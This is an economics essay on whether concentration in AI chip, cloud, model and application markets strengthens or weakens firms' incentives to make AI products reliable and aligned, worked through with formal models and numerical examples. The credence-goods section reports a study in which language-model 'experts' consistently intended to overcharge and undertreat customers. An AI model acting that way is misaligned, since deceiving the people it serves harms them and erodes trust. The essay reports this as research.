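# Market Concentration and the Incentive to Make AI Products Reliable and Aligned

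## What do concentration, reliability and alignment mean for AI products?

Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms make most of the sales in a market. It is high in several of the markets behind artificial intelligence. Nvidia supplies more than half of the world's AI computing power, three companies sell most cloud computing, and a handful of laboratories train the most capable models. Economists understand how the number of sellers affects prices better than how it affects quality. For AI products, quality includes some unusual things, such as whether a chatbot gives a true answer to a user who cannot check it, or whether an autonomous program avoids interfering with other people's computers. Firms must spend money to get these things right. Whether they gain enough to justify the expense, and whether more rivals would strengthen or weaken their incentive to spend, depends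 on the structure of the market and on who notices when a product fails.

### Measuring concentration

The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share of sales. If four firms have shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so the leader in this example accounts for more than half of the total. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, here about 3.3.

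US competition authorities use the index to screen mergers. Under the Justice Department's *Guideline 1*, part of the guidelines that the department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued jointly in 2023, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. A market of six equal firms has an index of 1,667, and one of five has an index of 2,000. The agencies presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the index by more than 100 and either leaves it above 1,800 or gives the merged firm more than 30 per cent of the market. The firms may try to rebut the presumption. The rise equals twice the product of the merging firms' shares, so if the two smallest firms in the example merged, it would be 2 × 20 × 10 = 400. In *Merger Guidelines*, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson (2025) told staff to keep using the 2023 text to review deals.

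Market power, as distinct from concentration, is a firm's ability to raise its price or lower its quality without losing most of its customers. The index measures it only under particular assumptions. In Antoine Augustin Cournot's model, firms choose how much to produce, and the average mark-up (weighted by market share, as a fraction of price) equals the index, on a scale from 0 to 1, divided by the price elasticity of demand. An index of 3,000 and an elasticity of 2 therefore give a mark-up of 0.3 / 2, or 15 per cent. In Joseph Bertrand's model, where firms set prices, two firms selling identical products are enough to push the price down to the cost of producing one more unit, even at an index of 5,000. Conversely, a seller with a small share can have considerable power over customers who would find it difficult or expensive to leave.

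The early market for generative AI came close to Bertrand's case. Korinek and Vipra (2024) reported in *Concentrating Intelligence* that at the end of 2023 OpenAI took 39 per cent of spending, Microsoft 30 per cent with products that ran on OpenAI's models, and Google 7 per cent. Those shares alone put the index at 2,470 or more. It rises to at least 4,810 if OpenAI and Microsoft are counted as one supplier, which is defensible because the same model powered both. Yet OpenAI cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92 per cent in less than twenty months, the leading laboratories' prices barely covered their running costs, and by November 2024 sixteen laboratories had models that outperformed the original GPT-4.

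For markets like this, Reiko Aoki of the Japan Fair Trade Commission proposes a dashboard instead of a single number in *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets* (2026). It covers market power, entry and scaling, innovation, changes in firms' rank, switching, and access to strategic inputs, with weights that vary by technology and over time. This is closer to what one wants to know, but it gives up a clear threshold, since two officials who chose different weights could draw different conclusions from the same dashboard.

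### Reliability and alignment as product quality

Reliability is how consistently a product does what its seller led the buyer to expect. Small differences in reliability matter more for AI agents than for chatbots, because an agent works through many steps. If each step independently has a 99 per cent chance of success and the agent cannot recover from a mistake, it completes a fifty-step task 61 per cent of the time. If the chance is 98 per cent, it completes the task 36 per cent of the time.

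Alignment is how closely an AI system's behaviour matches the intentions and interests of its users and of others it affects. A system can have either reliability or alignment without the other. A chatbot that praises every business plan may consistently do what its users expect and enjoy, but still serve their interests badly. A model that writes fraudulent emails on request does what its user intends but harms the recipients.

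For the seller, reliability and alignment are part of product quality, as good brakes are in a car. They cost money in testing, training and delay, and the return on that money depends heavily on who finds out about a failure.

Buyers can spot some failures before they purchase a product. For example, a firm that transcribes court hearings might test a speech model on its own recordings, find that it garbles names, and buy a competitor's model instead, so the first seller immediately loses the sale.

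Other failures stay hidden for a long time, or forever. For example, a coding assistant might write a program that runs correctly but contains a security hole. Perhaps nobody ever finds the hole, or an attacker finds it two years later. By then the seller has long been paid, and the buyer may never connect the loss to the tool.

In the remaining case, the harm falls on third parties, who neither bought nor sold the product. For example, a fraudster might use a voice-cloning service to imitate a man's daughter and empty his bank account. Better-informed customers would not help the victim, because the service already does what its customer, the fraudster, wants.

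The same defect can fall under different cases for different people. The security hole is visible to a bank that tests code before it buys the tool, hidden from a small shop, and a third-party harm to the shop's customers when their card numbers leak. The person who sees a failure also can't always act on it. Korinek and Vipra describe US hospitals where nurses need a doctor's approval to disregard an algorithm's assessment of a patient, and face a penalty if the algorithm turns out to be right. Nurses may then follow the algorithm even when they know it is wrong, so patients can be harmed by errors in software that the hospital chose.

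This distinction affects how to read the standard evidence on competition between models. Korinek and Vipra rely on LMSYS, a public leaderboard where people put a request to two models and vote for the better reply. The votes are turned into ratings using the system for chess players, in which a model with a lead of Δ points wins with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400)). In November 2024 OpenAI's best model led Google's by 37 points, and so won about 55 per cent of the time. Korinek and Vipra concluded that the leading models were close substitutes, which is fair for visible quality. But votes cast a minute after reading an answer cannot reflect a security hole, or a false citation that the voter does not look up, so two models with similar ratings may differ greatly in their hidden failures.

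### The layers of the AI market

An AI product depends on a chain of markets, each with its own degree of concentration. Chip designers sell processors to cloud companies, which rent out computing power. Model providers train general AI models and sell access to them, and downstream firms build or run their own products on those models.

**Chips** are the most concentrated. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) reports estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI that give Nvidia over 60 per cent of total AI computing power, with Google and Amazon holding most of the rest. Nvidia alone therefore adds at least 3,600 to the index, twice the US threshold. An older, widely quoted figure, which Korinek and Vipra take from a bank's report of February 2024, gave Nvidia 98 per cent. That figure counts only graphics processors in data centres and omits the custom chips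 that Google and Amazon design, so the difference does not show that Nvidia's share collapsed. The newer estimates are also rough, with ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* that mostly span a factor of two. The new entrants have mainly been Nvidia's own large customers. Google designed its chips for its own use, and Epoch AI expected it to sell them to outside buyers such as Anthropic from 2026.

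**Cloud computing** is less concentrated than its reputation suggests. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026) gives estimates by the research firm Synergy of shares of worldwide spending: Amazon 28 per cent, Microsoft 20 and Google 15. These add up to 63 per cent, though the article also gives a combined figure of 67. The squares of the three shares sum to 1,409. If no other provider has more than 5 per cent, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for the whole market is below 1,600, under the US threshold for a highly concentrated market. Shares and rankings are also changing. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that in the third quarter, when spending reached $168 billion, Google's share was up three points on the year and Amazon's was down three, and Anthropic and SpaceX entered the ten largest providers for the first time. Synergy Research Group's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud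 Revenues to $119 Billion* shows that CoreWeave, a specialist in AI computing, had joined the ten largest by the end of 2025, from almost nothing two years earlier.

General cloud spending, however, includes a great deal of ordinary storage and software. For AI computing alone, Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The largest owners have increased their share even though new firms have entered.

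Concentration in **models** is harder to measure. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, count OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI at the frontier, with a larger group of developers about six months behind. They cite a March 2026 report that put OpenAI's annualised revenue above $25 billion, with Anthropic narrowing the gap. Revenue shares leave out the open-weight models that Meta, DeepSeek and others have released, which anyone may download and run. A free model adds nothing to its maker's sales but still limits what rivals can charge. Entry at the frontier is very expensive but possible. xAI placed a model in the top three of the leaderboard within seventeen months of its founding in 2023.

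**Applications** form many markets, because a legal research tool does not compete with a coding assistant. The largest product is ChatGPT, which had 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to Goldstein and Salib. Entry is cheap. Outsiders made more than a hundred thousand customised versions of ChatGPT within a year of OpenAI allowing them to, according to Korinek and Vipra. Many of these newcomers depend on suppliers that also compete with them, since Google and Microsoft build their own AI into email and office software.

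### Forces towards concentration and against it

Training is the main fixed cost. GPT-4 cost about $100 million to train, and spending on computing for frontier models has roughly tripled each year for fifteen years. Answering one more query costs little by comparison. A firm with fixed cost F and a cost c per query serves Q queries for F + cQ, while two firms that divide the queries between them spend 2F + cQ. One supplier is always cheaper in this case, which is the defining feature of a natural monopoly. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have argued that AI has this feature.

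Goldstein and Salib respond that F matters relative to the size of the market. They compare a training run of perhaps $1 billion with about $5 billion in running costs and more than $10 billion in revenue, and do not think a cost of that size keeps competitors out. The weak point in their argument is the revenue figure, which assumes that competition has not yet pushed prices down. Korinek and Vipra observed prices close to running cost in 2024, and at those prices no company recovers F. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that the frontier companies lose money, but attribute the losses to spending on research and growth.

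Economies of scope add to the advantage of size. The same model can edit prose, check code and plan a holiday, so a firm that has trained one can enter a new line of business for little more than the cost of adapting it.

A third force is data feedback, in which more users generate more data, which improves the model and attracts more users. Korinek and Vipra think this loop is real but not the main source of better models, and Goldstein and Salib think it has weakened further since late 2024. Developers now make much of their progress through reinforcement learning, where a model is trained on problems with checkable answers in environments that engineers build. Korinek and Vipra take more seriously a different loop, in which a laboratory with better models can use them to write code and do research, and so reach the next generation sooner. If the laboratory keeps its best model for its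 own use, followers cannot easily copy that advantage.

Some companies are vertically integrated, meaning they operate in several layers. Google designs chips, runs a cloud, trains models and sells applications, and Epoch AI found that it held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025 because of its own chips. Such a firm could deny rivals computing power or customers, but it could also check quality at every layer, which an outside buyer of a model cannot do. Google's chips are also the most serious challenge to Nvidia, so vertical integration can reduce competition in one layer while increasing it in another.

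The main force against concentration is imitation. Goldstein and Salib point to DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory that in late 2024 reported training a model far better than GPT-4 for just over $5 million, excluding earlier research. They give two reasons why imitation is cheap. First, better methods halve the cost of reaching a given level of performance about every eight months. Second, performance rises slowly with computing power. For example, if a model's error falls with the 0.05 power of computing, a firm that uses a tenth as much computing has an error only 12 per cent higher.

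The eight-month figure does not support their argument on its own. At that rate, matching a $100 million model still costs about $59 million six months later. The cost falls to about $9 million after 28 months, roughly the time between the end of GPT-4's training and DeepSeek's announcement. Falling costs thus explain why a two-year-old model is easy to reproduce. To stay six months behind on a small budget, a follower also needs the second effect, and must find customers who do not mind a slightly worse model. Many customers will not mind, but 12 per cent more error can matter a lot to someone whose agents run through fifty steps at a time.

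### Where the market is heading

Expert opinion has changed with the market. In an earlier draft of their paper, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) saw OpenAI and Google well ahead and expected concentration at the frontier, with hard competition behind it. By November of that year, they were describing fierce competition at the frontier too. But they still warned of concentration, noting that digital platforms also went through years of loss-making rivalry before a shake-out left one or a few survivors.

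Goldstein and Salib expect competition to last. They would leave the industry alone for now even if some market power appeared, because the hope of temporary profit encourages firms to innovate. Narechania and Sitaraman want regulation before a monopolist is strong enough to resist it.

In *Who Wins AI?*, Maximilian Gahntz (2026) describes four possible markets, depending on how interchangeable models become and how much capital it takes to build one, without predicting which will occur. If models are interchangeable and cheap to build, they resemble generic medicines, and value moves to applications. If they are interchangeable but expensive, they resemble crude oil, sold by a few very large companies. Cheap but distinct models would produce many specialised leaders. Expensive, distinct models would produce a market for the technology giants, the only outcome that would justify the frontier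 laboratories' present valuations. Chip and computing suppliers do well in all four. When models are generic, a downstream firm can drop a provider whose model fails, provided the firm can detect the failure. When a few giants sell models that nobody can replace, their decisions about testing determine how reliable AI products are for nearly everyone, and one fault can reach many users at once.

Several independent laboratories can survive if new models earn back their training costs before competitors match them. Otherwise, the laboratories depend on investors to keep funding them, and the firms best placed to outlast a fall in funding are those with other income, such as Google, Microsoft and Meta. Tom Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that dominant firms could absorb their rivals in a crash unless regulators act first, and compares this with the railroads.

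## Does a seller with few rivals choose a lower level of safety?

Suppose the AI industry shrank to a single supplier whose customers could see exactly how safe its product was. In the simplest economic model, that supplier would make its product as safe as competing firms would, but charge more and sell less. This result depends on a few assumptions about costs and buyers. If one of them fails, a monopolist may choose either less or more safety than competing firms would.

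### When market structure makes no difference

Let x be the level of safety, c(x) the cost of making one unit at that level, and h(x) the harm that a buyer should expect from one unit. More safety raises c and lowers h. If q units are on sale, and the last of them would be worth u′(q) to its buyer if it were perfectly safe, the buyer will pay u′(q) − h(x) for it. A monopolist's profit is therefore

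q[u′(q) − h(x)] − q·c(x) = q[u′(q) − (c(x) + h(x))].

However many units the monopolist sells, it earns most by choosing the x that minimises c(x) + h(x), where c′(x) + h′(x) = 0. Competing firms choose the same x. Their buyers compare products by price plus expected harm. When competition has pushed price down to cost, that total is c(x) + h(x), and a firm that doesn't minimise it loses its customers.

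For example, a company that transcribes doctors' notes might run each recording through its model once, twice or three times and compare the results. One pass costs 2 cents and leaves errors that cost a clinic 10 cents on average. Two passes cost 4 cents and leave 5 cents of harm, and three cost 6 cents and leave 4 cents of harm. The combined costs are 12, 9 and 10 cents, so two passes are best. Even a monopolist will offer the second pass, because it costs 2 cents and raises what clinics will pay by 5 cents. It will not offer the third, which costs 2 cents more and raises what they will pay by only 1 cent.

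Daughety and Reinganum (2016) show in *Market Structure, Liability, and Product Safety* that a monopolist sells too few units but makes each one as safe as it should be, whether buyers bear the harm themselves or the seller must compensate them in full. Full compensation moves the expected harm from the buyers' side of the calculation to the seller's costs, and the sum stays the same. Competition authorities could then ignore product safety, and courts could judge whether a product was safe enough without considering how many rivals its maker had.

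*Quality, Monopoly and Efficiency* (Sibly, 2003) describes a similar result for goods whose buyers care only about the total quality they consume, meaning the number of items multiplied by the quality of each. If costs rise in proportion to output, the cheapest way to deliver that total does not depend on how much the firm sells, so a monopolist picks the efficient quality. Sibly's exception is a household that may value high water pressure in case of fire but does not use more water because of it. A company that charges by the litre earns nothing extra by supplying that pressure, so it provides too little. Similarly, a business that pays for an AI model by the query might value a dependable emergency shutdown without making more queries because of it.

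### Buyers who differ

The neutrality result assumes that all buyers are alike. But a wrong transcript does more harm to a hospital than to a student, and a seller with one product and one price cannot satisfy both. In 1975 the economist Michael Spence argued that prices don't reflect how much quality is worth to buyers who would have bought anyway. A monopolist focuses on the marginal buyer, who would stop buying if the product became slightly worse or more expensive, because that buyer's willingness to pay sets the price for everyone. A planner trying to maximize total benefit would instead consider the average buyer.

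Suppose a monopolist has 100 buyers and could make a safety upgrade that costs 4 dollars per buyer. The upgrade is worth 6 dollars to buyers on average but only 3 dollars to the marginal buyer. It would create 600 dollars of benefit at a cost of 400 dollars, but the monopolist could raise its price by only 3 dollars without losing customers. It would therefore lose 100 dollars on the upgrade, so it does not make it. This case arises when the buyers who gain most from a product also have the most to lose from its failures. A hospital that saves thousands of hours with a transcription system would buy it with or without the upgrade, so its preference for the upgrade does not affect the seller's decision.

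If the values are reversed, so that the upgrade is worth 6 dollars to the marginal buyer and 3 on average, the monopolist raises its price by 6 dollars, spends 4 more per buyer, and gains 200 dollars in total. Its buyers receive 300 dollars of benefit but pay 600 dollars more, so the upgrade leaves buyers and seller together 100 dollars worse off. This could plausibly happen when enthusiasts barely notice a risk that makes more cautious people hesitate. For example, a company trying to win over nervous law firms might add confidentiality checks that most of its existing users would rather not pay for.

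The comparison holds the number of buyers fixed, but a monopolist also serves fewer people. Ellison points out in *Monopoly*, lecture notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that these two effects often work against each other. The monopolist gives its customers less quality than they collectively want, but those customers are the keenest buyers, who want high quality.

The effects can cancel exactly. Suppose buyers' taste for quality, θ, is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a product of quality s is worth θs to a buyer and costs s²/2 per unit to make. The monopolist chooses quality 2/3 and sells to the third of buyers who value quality most. A planner restricted to one version would choose the same quality but serve two thirds of buyers. If the planner could serve only the monopolist's customers, it would raise quality to 5/6. So a monopolist can provide too little safety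 for its own customers even when its product is as safe as the one the planner would choose for the whole market. If all buyers are identical, the marginal buyer is also the average buyer, and the neutrality result holds again.

### Cheap versions and expensive ones

One remedy is to sell several versions. When each unit's cost depends only on its own quality, competing firms will do this, because some firm can always profit by selling the 4-dollar upgrade to people who value it at more than that. A monopolist will too, but it has a reason to make the cheaper versions worse than their buyers would like.

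Mussa and Rosen explained why in *Monopoly and Product Quality* (1978). Suppose a unit of quality is worth 3 dollars to a casual user and 4 to a professional, there are equal numbers of each, and a product of quality q costs q²/2 dollars to make. Competing firms would sell quality 3 to casual users and quality 4 to professionals, each at cost. A monopolist would like to charge each group the full amount the product is worth to that group, but it cannot tell the groups apart, and professionals will buy the casual version if the professional one is too expensive.

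If the monopolist keeps the casual version at quality 3, it can charge 9 dollars for it and 13 dollars for the professional version. After production costs of 4.50 and 8 dollars, it earns 9.50 dollars from each pair of customers. If it cuts the casual version to quality 2, it can charge only 6 dollars for it, and its profit on that version falls from 4.50 to 4 dollars. But the casual version is now less tempting to professionals, so the monopolist can raise the price of the professional version to 14 dollars, which brings total profit per pair to 10 dollars. The professional version keeps its efficient quality of 4, while casual users get a worse product than the one they would willingly pay for.

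How much worse the cheap version gets depends on the ratio of casual users to professionals. With two casual users for every professional, the monopolist lowers the cheap version's quality only to 2.5. With three professionals for every casual user, it stops serving casual users. If safety is one of the features that professionals pay for, the people with the least to spend get the least safe product, even though they would pay more for the added safety than it would cost to provide.

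Mussa and Rosen's cost assumption suits cars better than software. A software company pays once to develop its best version and can then switch features off at almost no cost. Dall'Ara and Sartori (2026) study this kind of seller in *Screening in digital monopolies*. The efficient outcome is for every buyer to get the best version, since supplying a worse one saves nothing. The monopolist instead degrades the product for some buyers, as in Mussa and Rosen's model, and also develops a best version that is below the efficient quality.

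Dall'Ara and Sartori then add competitors, who choose how much quality to develop before they set prices. At least two firms can supply the second-best firm's version, so price competition makes it free, and only the leader can charge, for the quality it offers beyond that version. Fewer buyers then receive a degraded product, but the leader gains less from developing a better one, so the highest quality available falls.

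Their formulas give simple numbers when a product of quality q is worth θq to a buyer, with θ again spread evenly between 0 and 1, and costs q²/2 per head of the population to develop. The efficient outcome is for everybody to get a product of quality 0.5. A monopolist develops a quality of 0.25 and prices out half of the buyers. With two active firms, each picks a quality at random between 0 and 0.25, since a rival that could predict its choice would either beat it or stay out. The better product has an average quality of about 0.17, and the worse one, which is free, about 0.08.

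In this example, competition raises buyers' combined benefit from 0.031 to 0.052 per head. The total benefit to buyers and sellers falls from 0.0625 to 0.052, because two firms pay to develop worse products. With other cost functions, competition also raises the total, especially when most of the development cost doesn't depend on the quality the firm aims for.

If a regulator bans degraded versions, the monopolist in Dall'Ara and Sartori's model sells the full version to more people, but develops that version to a lower quality than it would have without the ban. Some buyers who would have bought the cheap version may get nothing.

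### Sales the seller already has

A firm that dominates a market already profits from its current product. If it releases a safer one, many of the buyers would otherwise have bought the old one, so the firm gains only the increase in profit. A newcomer has no existing profit to lose. Economists call this the replacement effect, which goes back to Kenneth Arrow's analysis of inventions that reduce production costs.

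The same arithmetic applies to safety when buyers can observe it, because they treat a dollar less of expected harm like a dollar off the price. Suppose a product's full cost, including expected harm, is 6 dollars a unit, and buyers want 10 − p units when the full price, also including expected harm, is p. A monopolist sets a full price of 8 dollars, sells 2 units and earns 4 dollars. If a safety improvement reduces the full cost to 4 dollars, the monopolist sets a full price of 7 dollars, sells 3 units and earns 9 dollars, so the improvement is worth 5 dollars to it.

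If many firms sold the product, the full price would be 6 dollars and buyers would take 4 units. An inventor who owned the improvement could charge those firms 2 dollars a unit for it and earn 8 dollars. So if the improvement cost 6 dollars to develop, the inventor would develop it and the monopolist would not. If it reduced the full cost to 1 dollar, the inventor would earn 20.25 dollars and the monopolist would gain 16.25. The difference is the 4 dollars of profit the monopolist was already earning without the improvement.

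The inventor needs a patent or some other way to charge for the improvement. If competing firms can copy it freely, the inventor earns nothing, and the monopolist's 5 dollars is the stronger incentive. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, finds that predictions about competition and innovation depend on whether the innovator has exclusive rights and whether the innovation creates a new product or lowers the cost of an existing one.

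New products can reverse the ranking even when the innovator has exclusive rights. In *Product Innovation Incentives*, Chen and Schwartz (2010) compare a secure monopolist with an innovator who must compete against independent sellers of the old product. The monopolist's new product takes some sales from its old one, but the monopolist can raise the old product's price so that the new one sells for more. When the two products suit different tastes, this advantage can outweigh the lost sales. They show that the ranking differs when one product is simply better than the other, as a safer version of the same product would be. The replacement effect is therefore a good reason to expect a monopolist to be slow with improvements that everyone wants, but a weaker one when the new product attracts different customers.

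### Safety as a design cost

In the transcription example, safety cost something for every recording. For much safety work, the firm instead pays once, and the benefit then applies to every unit. A carmaker designs an airbag before it sells any cars with one, and a drug company tests a medicine before it sells a single dose. Daughety and Reinganum analysed this case, in which the number of firms does affect safety, in their 2006 paper *Markets, torts and social inefficiency*.

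In the model, n firms each sell their own variety of a product to N identical buyers. Each firm first chooses a safety level x and pays t·x for it. The firms then see one another's choices and decide how much to produce. The law makes firms pay for the harm they cause, but settlements and trials do not fully compensate victims. Buyers subtract the uncompensated loss from what they will pay, so each firm bears all of the expected harm through its legal costs and a lower price. The full marginal cost F(x) is the sum of production cost, expected harm and trial costs for one unit. As safety rises from zero, F(x) falls to a minimum and then rises, because very safe units are expensive to make.

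Three numbers describe demand. The first unit is worth α to a buyer, each further unit of the same variety is worth β less than the one before, and each unit of a rival variety reduces the value by γ. If γ is zero the products are unrelated and each firm is a monopolist, and if γ equals β they are perfect substitutes. Firm i, selling qᵢ units to each buyer, earns

N·qᵢ[α − β·qᵢ − γ·(rivals' units per buyer) − F(xᵢ)] − t·xᵢ.

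A monopolist sells q = (α − F(x))/2β units to each buyer and sets safety where −N·q·F′(x) = t. The left side is the saving per unit from a little more safety, times the number of units sold, and the right side is the cost of that safety. A firm with more customers spreads the design cost over more units, so it chooses more safety. Because t is positive, the firm always chooses less safety than the level that minimises F, the level the neutrality result would predict.

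With n firms the two conditions become

q = (α − F(x)) / (2β + (n − 1)γ)

−N·q·F′(x)·B = t, where B = 1 + γ²(n − 1) / [(2β − γ)(2β + (n − 1)γ)].

When a firm has rivals, it sells fewer units, which reduces its return on safety. But B is greater than 1, because a safer product also takes business from rivals. When a firm lowers its full cost, it produces more, and its rivals see this and produce less. Daughety and Reinganum prove that adding firms always lowers the safety of each product, because the loss of volume outweighs the business stealing. As the products become closer substitutes, safety first falls, then rises as business stealing becomes more effective.

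The paper compares these choices with those of a regulator that sets the safety level but lets the firms decide how much to produce. The regulator replaces B with (3β + (n − 1)γ)/(2β + (n − 1)γ), which equals 1.5 for a monopoly. When the full cost falls, the monopolist sells more, and its buyers gain 50 cents for every dollar it gains before design costs. The monopolist ignores the buyers' gain, but the regulator counts it. The regulator also places no value on business stealing, since one firm's gain is another's loss.

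In an example with α = 10, β = 1, N = 100, t = 200 and F(x) = 4 + (2 − x)², a safety level of x = 2 would minimise the full marginal cost. If y = 2 − x, the monopolist's condition reduces to y(6 − y²) = 2, which gives y = 0.34 and a safety level of x = 1.66. The other cases follow in the same way.

| Firms | γ | Safety chosen | Safety a regulator would set | Units per buyer from each firm | Profit per firm |
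|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1.660 | 1.776 | 2.94 | 534 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.599 | 1.698 | 2.34 | 226 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.616 | 1.616 | 1.95 | 57 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.539 | 1.437 | 1.45 | −98 |

The monopolist makes the safest product in the table, but it is still less safe than the regulator wants. With two firms, safety falls as the products become more alike, reaching its lowest point of 1.594 when γ is two thirds. It then rises to 1.616 when the products are identical, which is still below the monopolist's level.

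Two firms selling identical products choose the same level of safety as the regulator would, and three choose a higher level. That level is excessive only by the standard of a regulator who takes the number of firms as given and counts the cost of developing the same protection three times. But each of the three firms loses about 98, so this market would not last without outside money. With 200 buyers instead of 100, each of the three would earn about 87 and choose a safety level of 1.776, compared with the regulator's 1.730. A larger market raises safety and lets more firms survive. One firm serving the same 200 buyers would choose 1.833.

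These differences in safety are small compared with the effect of competition on prices. When a second firm with an identical product joins the monopolist, safety falls by less than 3 per cent, while buyers' total gain from the product, after subtracting the price and expected harm, rises from 433 to 761. Buyers in this example should therefore prefer two firms, despite the slightly lower safety.

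In Daughety and Reinganum's model, firms compete by choosing quantities. If they competed by setting prices, a firm that made its product safer would lose part of the gain because its rivals would respond by cutting their prices. Too little safety would then be more likely. When the products are close substitutes, the firms choose their safety levels at random, so the model no longer predicts a single level.

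The results also change when the product can harm third parties. These people are not buyers, so they cannot lower the price by refusing to pay, and the firm ignores any part of their loss that the courts do not make it cover. If design costs are negligible, firms always supply too little safety in this case, regardless of how many firms there are or how similar their products are.

There is an exception when design costs are substantial. A safer product attracts more use, which exposes more outsiders to harm. If extra safety does little to protect outsiders but greatly increases sales, it can raise the total harm to them. Daughety and Reinganum suggest that a sleeping pill might fit this description if research could reduce its common side effects but not a rare one that makes some patients violent. An AI coding agent could be similar if its developer made it much less likely to damage its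 user's files but no less likely to attack other people's systems.

### Which assumptions fit AI products?

Some AI safety measures cost money on every use, such as having a second model check each answer or a person approve an agent's payments. If customers can see the benefit and value it similarly, the neutrality result applies to these measures, and a monopolist has no more reason to skimp on them than a competitive firm does.

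Alignment training and tests for dangerous behaviour are closer to an airbag design, because a developer pays for them before release and they cost about the same for a thousand users as for a hundred million. A $90 million testing programme would cost 10 cents per user for ChatGPT, which has 900 million weekly users, but $10 per user for a rival with 9 million. Daughety and Reinganum's model is therefore the most suitable starting point for general AI models, and large developers have an advantage in paying for safety. They may not use this advantage fully, since even the monopolist in the example chose less safety than the regulator wanted.

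Competition can encourage safety through business stealing, in which a firm with a safer product takes customers from its rivals. This effect is strongest when products are close substitutes, as leading AI models appeared to be in the leaderboard votes of 2024. A developer with a visibly more dependable model could therefore expect to win many customers. Two features of the industry weaken this incentive. First, developers often respond to a rival by cutting prices, and safety is less profitable in the version of the economic model where firms compete on price. However, a shortage of computing power can limit how much developers sell and bring them closer to competing on quantity. Second, developers imitate one another quickly. The economic model assumes that each firm must pay for its own safety and that a lead lasts long enough for rivals to reduce their output. A developer gains much less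 if its safety method appears in a competitor's product three months later.

The model also requires firms to cover their costs. Investors subsidise the AI laboratories, and a subsidised industry can hold more firms than its sales would support. Each firm then has a small share of the customers over whom to spread its safety spending. The three firms with 100 buyers in the example are in this situation, and they choose the lowest safety level in the table. If investors stopped subsidising the industry and one or two firms closed, the remaining firms would have more customers and a stronger reason to invest in safety, but also more power to raise prices and degrade their cheaper versions.

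AI providers can easily sell versions of different quality, for example by offering access to a smaller model or reserving their best monitoring for business customers. Smaller models are cheaper to run, so a cheap tier is not by itself a sign of deliberate degradation. There is more reason to suspect it when a provider keeps a safeguard for its most expensive plan, even though it has already built the safeguard and could switch it on for everyone at almost no cost.

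Spence's marginal buyer matters most for safeguards that inconvenience people. The average customer may highly value a filter that prevents serious mistakes but also blocks some legitimate requests, while a customer about to leave for another service may rather not have it. Competition does not remove this problem when every provider is trying to win the same impatient customers, unless some find it profitable to specialise in careful ones.

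All these incentives depend on buyers paying less for a product as soon as it becomes less safe. Daughety and Reinganum note in their 2016 chapter that if buyers cannot see how safe the product is and the seller bears no liability, the seller will spend nothing on safety, and sensible buyers will expect this.

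## Does reputation protect buyers who cannot judge reliability?

A seller who wants customers to return has a reason to be careful even when they cannot inspect what they are buying, because disappointed customers will go elsewhere and may warn others. But this only disciplines the seller if customers find out about failures and the seller loses something valuable when they leave.

### Experience goods and credence goods

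Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, distinguish products by when buyers learn their quality. Buyers can inspect clothes in the shop, but they have to drink a wine to know whether it is good, which makes wine an experience good. Buyers of a credence good may not know its quality even after using it. For example, a driver whose car runs again after a repair cannot tell whether it needed a new gearbox.

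Buyers discover some faults in AI outputs after using them, but may never discover others. A programmer soon learns whether a model's code runs, but may never learn that it contains a security hole. A lawyer learns that a citation is false when the judge looks it up, but not that a better argument was available. Someone who recovers after following a chatbot's medical advice may not know whether the advice helped, since they might have recovered anyway.

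*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) uses a standard model of expert services to study AI advice as a credence good. A customer has either a big problem or a small one, with equal probability, and solving it is worth 10. The expert can tell which it is. A thorough treatment costs the expert 6 and solves either problem, while a basic one costs 2 and solves only the small one. If customers cannot check anything, a selfish expert always gives the basic treatment and bills for the thorough one. Competition then pushes the price down to 3. At that price, customers gain 2 on average and experts gain 1. Giving every customer the right treatment would create an average total gain of 6, so half of the possible gain is lost even though the price is close to cost.

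Real people did better than this prediction because some experts were honest and some customers trusted them. Language models did worse, and no transaction succeeded when they played both roles and experts faced no liability. The model experts set high prices and consistently intended to cheat, and the model customers stayed away. But the encounters were one-off, so experts had no future business to protect.

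### The margin that makes honesty pay

Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that goldsmiths earn more than equally skilled workmen because customers trust them with precious metals. Klein and Leffler modeled this idea in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981). They assume that courts do not enforce promises about quality and that firms do not value honesty for its own sake. In the model, customers talk to one another, so a firm that cheats one loses them all in the next period.

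Suppose a seller earns a margin of m per customer in each period and could save s by secretly lowering quality. A discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, gives the present value of a dollar received one period later. If customers detect cheating with probability d in each period, the seller stays honest when

d · δm/(1 − δ) ≥ s, or m ≥ s(1 − δ)/(dδ).

The left side of the first inequality is the future margin the seller expects to lose. If cheating saves 2 per period and the discount factor is 0.9, the seller needs a margin of at least 0.22 when customers always detect cheating. If they detect it in one period out of ten, the margin must be at least 2.22, which is more than the saving. If they detect it in one period out of fifty, the margin must be at least 11.11.

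The necessary price also rises if customers take longer to learn about quality, as Rasmusen and Perri (2001) point out in *Can High Prices Ensure Product Quality*. In the example, if customers always discover cheating but only after ten periods, the seller needs a margin of 3.74. Reputation is therefore a much better safeguard against a chatbot that is often unavailable than against one that writes insecure code.

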